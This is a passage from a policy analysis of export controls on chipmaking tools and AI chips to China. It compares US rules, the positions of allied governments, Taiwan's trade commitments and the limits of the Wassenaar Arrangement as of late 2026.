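The penalties for ignoring the rule could be severe. ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. ASML could not build its machines without that technology. But the United States would hesitate to cut ASML off, because the American chip industry needs EUV machines and only ASML makes them, so Washington gains more from threatening the penalties than from imposing them.

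By December 2026, supporters had tied the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress aimed to pass before the end of the year. IO+ reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support for further restrictions on exports of chip technology to China.

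### Dutch and Japanese objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American territory. In November 2026 its foreign ministry told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". The prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything they could to have the proposal dropped, and Sjoerdsma planned to argue for this in Washington in the second week of December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on restrictions through consultation.

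Wassenaar's paragraph II.3 leaves export decisions to each member state's national discretion. The House committee objects that allied governments act too slowly. In October 2024, its leaders warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls would lose their effect if updates took a year or more. The committee's objection and the case for national discretion both have some merit. Slow updates gave Chinese fabs time to buy older machines, but a rule that Washington can impose after 150 days leaves its allies little room to negotiate.

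ASML also objects on commercial grounds. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only lead Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes a similar effect on American toolmakers, whose machines Chinese fabs are replacing with Chinese and third-country ones. If the United States extended its controls to Dutch and Japanese tools, Chinese suppliers would be the main alternative left.

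The House committee answers that China set targets for making its own lithography machines in 2015, long before the broad controls, and already spends as much on toolmakers as they can absorb. It also argues that restricting only a few tools lets Chinese companies develop replacements one at a time, with paying customers to help them improve. China's early targets show that it would have sought independence anyway, but controls could still affect the pace, which is the subject of Dassen's argument.

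Japanese companies have at least as much at stake. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that up to 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue came from China in 2024, a larger share than ASML's or Applied Materials'. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could affect, but reports no objection from the Japanese government comparable to the Dutch one.

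In April 2024, before Congress took up the bill, Japan's economy ministry called for stronger catch-all controls related to conventional weapons and clearer warning signs for risky transactions, according to CSIS. Japan's rules differ most from American ones in their catch-all controls. If Japan extended these controls to the fabs on the American lists, it could close much of the gap under its own law, without an American order or a change to Wassenaar.

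## Which features matter for AI chips

The United States can control most of the world's leading AI chips alone, because American companies design them. No Dutch or Japanese company sells a comparable chip, so a Chinese buyer refused by Washington can't order one from another Wassenaar member. The buyer can still go through a reseller in a third country or rent chips in a foreign data centre. Washington can also later approve the sale.

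### Who makes what

Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Many of the companies that assemble Nvidia's processors into servers are also in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times article *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

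| Stage | Main suppliers | Can a refused buyer turn to another country? |
|---|---|---|
| Design of leading AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (US) | Only to weaker Chinese designs |
| Contract manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | Sometimes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Yes, unless American law stops the sale |

An Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is subject to American licensing rules even if it never enters the United States, because the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. A duty to consult before undercutting would therefore have little effect on finished chips. The main alternatives are Chinese chips, which no Wassenaar rule can restrict. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes these chips as cornering the Chinese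 market.

### Memory and contract manufacturing

Chinese chip designers also need memory and a factory, which more than one country can supply. If the United States refused to let Micron sell HBM to a Chinese company, South Korea could approve the same sale by SK Hynix. Both countries are Wassenaar members, so a consultation rule could apply if the memory were on the common list.

In December 2024 the United States used its own law, rather than Wassenaar, to impose controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that also apply to memory made in South Korea. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the package as aiming to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Neither aim fits Wassenaar's purposes unless a government can connect it to military capabilities. South Korea could still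 press for different terms, but its companies could not lawfully ignore a US refusal to grant a license.

Contract manufacturing caused a different problem. TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and one of them was found in a Huawei processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. No government had refused Sophgo's order, so there was no refusal to undercut or discuss.

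The United States responded by shifting the burden of proof to chip factories. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and so need a licence, unless it can show otherwise or the designer is one the rules accept. Yee (2026) reports in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* that in August 2026 the chairman of the House China committee asked the Commerce Department to clarify that this rule was still in force. In November the department tightened the rule, leaving factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is based in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

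### Resale and remote use

Smugglers route finished chips through countries where the buyer looks acceptable. Ching-Fu Lin, a Taiwanese law professor, describes an American case in QOSHE's *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*. Prosecutors indicted three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, accusing them of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

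Wassenaar's denial notifications and undercut notices both depend on a member first refusing an export licence. A smuggler can avoid a refusal by naming a plausible company in Malaysia on the application, or by buying chips the exporter has already shipped. In either case there is no refusal to report, so sharing refusals faster would not help the other members.

Goods can also be diverted through a member country, and members don't have to report when they refuse an export to another member. In May 2026, Taiwan detained people it suspected of sending servers to Hong Kong through Japan.

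Remote use is even harder to fit into export controls, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia receives no goods. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the American position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which officials concluded that export control law did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. They repeated this in 2014. Wassenaar's central commitment also concerns transfers of listed items, and rented chips stay in their data centre.

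### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department brought into force an interim rule aimed at both leaks. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

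Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide from another law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

Suppose a data-centre company in Japan owns 2,000 H200s. It can rent 500 to a Chinese AI developer without a licence, because they add up to about 7.9 million. Renting out 1,000 would require a licence, because the total would be 15.8 million. This would be true even if the chips were split between two linked sites, since linked sites count together. The company would also need a licence if it had bought the chips for Japanese customers and switched to the Chinese developer later. Data centres that were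 already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

Three parts of this rule would not fit within Wassenaar.

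Wassenaar's members have promised not to direct the Arrangement against any state, which is a bigger obstacle to controlling AI chips than chipmaking tools. Governments can control tools without naming a target because a licensing officer sees where each machine is going. Chips for a data centre in Japan go to Japan whether the data centre's customers are Japanese or Chinese. Only the customer's home country separates a permitted use from a restricted one, so the governments applying such a control have to agree on which countries to restrict.

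**It reaches civil uses.** A Chinese company training a chatbot for office workers counts towards the threshold even if it has no military customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies this by arguing that the same computing power could support models used for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because it considers them less of a threat. Wassenaar's pledge protects all "bona fide civil transactions", but American officials have chosen which civil uses to exempt. Data-centre operators may struggle to enforce this distinction, since a customer can switch the same chips from running recommendations to training a chatbot.

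**It threatens other governments.** The department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures such as import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the American control system, and penalties for the foreign companies and people involved. Wassenaar has no penalties even for its own members. The American threat gives Malaysia and Singapore a reason to investigate resellers, though they had no part in writing the rule. The department has promised only to consider these measures, so the threat's effect also depends on whether those governments believe it would carry them out.

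Under the exemption for American-owned companies, a Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence while a nearby American competitor can receive the same chips without one, subject to reporting. CoCom's European members complained of similar advantages for American computer makers. The security argument for the exemption is that Washington can investigate and punish a company at home more easily than one abroad. But the Super Micro indictment concerns people linked to an American company, so an American headquarters does not guarantee compliance.

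The rule also stops short of denial, because officials will review applications from data centres case by case, without a presumption of refusal. How much computing power Chinese companies lose will depend on their decisions. The first visible effect has been delay. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026) that the server maker Gigabyte has paused some orders for Southeast Asia until it gets licences. The region accounts for 20–25% of Gigabyte's server business, and the company says demand has not fallen. The pause affects legitimate trade, so it isn't evidence that smuggling has slowed.

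### Taiwan's position

Taiwan is the most important place for enforcing chip controls outside the United States, yet it has no vote on Wassenaar's lists and no right to the members' notifications. In June 2026, sending AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime under Taiwan's own law, though it could break American rules, so prosecutors held the suspects in the Japan case for falsifying documents instead.

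The United States has dealt with this gap through trade. On 12 February 2026 the two sides signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Because they have no formal diplomatic relations, the parties named in AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* are the two offices that stand in for embassies. The United States agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In return, alongside commitments on trade and investment, Taiwan accepted several duties on export controls, which Lin goes through clause by clause:

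- adopt further measures against the diversion of advanced chips, computing equipment and chipmaking tools to "covered nations", which are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran;
- align its controls on semiconductors with the American foreign direct product rule;
- create catch-all controls for reasons other than weapons of mass destruction, and control intangible transfers of technology;
- consult the United States regularly about restricting dealings with companies on American blacklists.

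These clauses name targets and move towards a common control policy, neither of which Wassenaar's members have done. The clause on catch-all controls differs less from Wassenaar, because Wassenaar's members agreed in 2003 to control unlisted goods meant for military use in countries under an arms embargo. The agreement with these clauses also makes Taiwan's government responsible for enforcing chip controls. Lin welcomes this because the controls had relied too heavily on TSMC's compliance with foreign law.

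The practical meaning of "alignment" is less clear. It could mean only that Taiwan would put the same chips on its own list and prosecute people who export them without a licence, or it could mean that Taiwan would also follow American decisions about each buyer. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, seemed to favour something closer to the narrower meaning when he said in October that "some of our measures" would correspond to American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that he planned to add AI servers and the latest chips to the control list, with up to five years in prison for smuggling them. His ministry was still drafting the rules in early December.

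Taiwan has reasons to keep some freedom to decide which companies to list. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) wants Taiwan to close gaps by reviewing companies that the United States listed before 2022, but not to adopt every American listing automatically. China can also retaliate. Economists in Taipei have warned that it could use countersanctions rules introduced in April to stop Taiwanese engineers based in Shanghai from leaving.

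Domestic politics in Taiwan may also limit its trade agreement with the United States. In February, Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) predicted that the agreement would struggle to pass the legislature, which must approve it, because the governing party lacks a majority there.

Alignment could also keep controls from lasting, because if Taiwan ties its licensing to American decisions, it will loosen its controls whenever Washington does.

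### When the main supplier relaxes

The United States changed its policy on selling Nvidia's chips to China several times in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Assured Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200 | Looser |
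| January 2026 | Replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made the January change, limits a chip's shipments to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that these sales won't take factory capacity from American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users. These conditions protect American supply and limit how many chips China can buy, but they allow Chinese companies to train AI models on those chips.

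Washington went on to approve ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had pushed staff to speed up the approvals.

Even so, few of the chips reached mainland China, and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. Beijing restricted imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it began letting in H200s case by case, but required each company to keep most of its American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

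Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. The last figure needs some caution, because that quarter's sales can account for only a small part of such a stockpile. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs.

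On these figures, the Chinese government did more in 2026 to keep H200s out of mainland China than the US government did. Policymakers trying to deny China technology can hardly rely on Beijing to keep doing so. If Beijing decided that its AI companies needed the chips more than its chipmakers needed protection, it could let in the H200s held in Hong Kong without American approval, because US rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China.

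### Would an allied veto have mattered?

If Wassenaar's members had been able to veto each other's exports, as CoCom's members could, and H200s had been on the common list, any member could have blocked the sales that the January rule made possible.

Two American allies, the Netherlands and Japan, had reason to object. They had given up sales of chipmaking tools, partly at American urging, to slow China's production of advanced chips. Washington made that sacrifice less valuable when it licensed sales of finished chips to Chinese companies. With a veto, the two governments could have bargained, for example by approving H200 sales only if the United States stopped pressing them over older lithography machines.

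America's allies probably would not have gone further. In the mid-1970s, CoCom's members did not refuse any American request for an exception. Today's allies rely on American chips for their AI industries and on American forces for their defence, and they have been negotiating with the United States over tariffs. South Korea would also have had a commercial reason not to object, because its companies sell memory for AI chips. A veto is most useful to a government that can withstand the other side's anger, and in CoCom that government was usually the United States.

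Taiwan has the most direct security interest in China's military strength, but it would have had no veto because it isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its planned controls on exports to China might not have helped either. Under the H200 arrangement, the chips went from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, and then to China, so Taiwan would have had to object to an export to its most important partner.

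A veto would therefore probably have delayed the sales and given allies something to bargain with. It could have stopped the sales only if an ally had been willing to confront Washington. In 2026, it would have kept relatively few chips out of mainland China beyond those Beijing was already turning away.

### How the rankings compare

The table ranks Wassenaar's features by how much each one limits denial, with 1 limiting it most. The order is a judgement, and features in neighbouring ranks differ only slightly.

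| Feature | Tools | AI chips | Main reason for the chip ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government licenses alone | 1 | 1 | The main supplier can reverse its own policy |
| Any member can block changes to the lists | 2 | 2 | Countries outside the group lack an agreed entry to copy |
| No named target | 6 | 3 | Controls on remote use depend on the customer's home country |
| No export veto | 4 | 4 | Allies could delay American sales but would rarely block them |
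| No duty to consult before undercutting | 3 | 5 | Rival suppliers matter mainly for memory and manufacturing |
| Late notice of refusals | 5 | 6 | Smugglers and remote users avoid refusals |

National discretion is the most important feature for both chips and chipmaking tools. Three governments with similar aims applied different rules to tools for the same Chinese fabs. For chips, US rules cover most of the supply, so the consistency of US policy matters more than its agreement with other governments' policies. A shared licensing policy would help in both cases, but for chips it would have to bind the United States, which has shown little interest in that.

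Members' power to veto list entries matters for chips mainly because of its effect on countries outside the Arrangement. Taiwan and Singapore have controls similar to Wassenaar's. If all 42 members had agreed on an entry for AI chips and servers, Taiwan's prosecutors might have had a suitable offence to charge earlier. Russia's veto makes such an entry unlikely.

AI chips differ most clearly from chipmaking tools in how much undercutting and a named target matter. A consultation rule could settle some disputes over chipmaking tools, but there would be few such disputes over finished AI chips. Naming a target adds little for a machine that stays in a Chinese factory, but it is necessary when the chips are in Japan or Malaysia and the user is in China.

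None of these features accounts for most of the smuggling. Even if Wassenaar had CoCom's veto and the Australia Group's consultations, its members would need someone to check that servers sold to a Malaysian company were running in Malaysia, and to find out who was renting them. Most of that work falls to governments outside the Arrangement.
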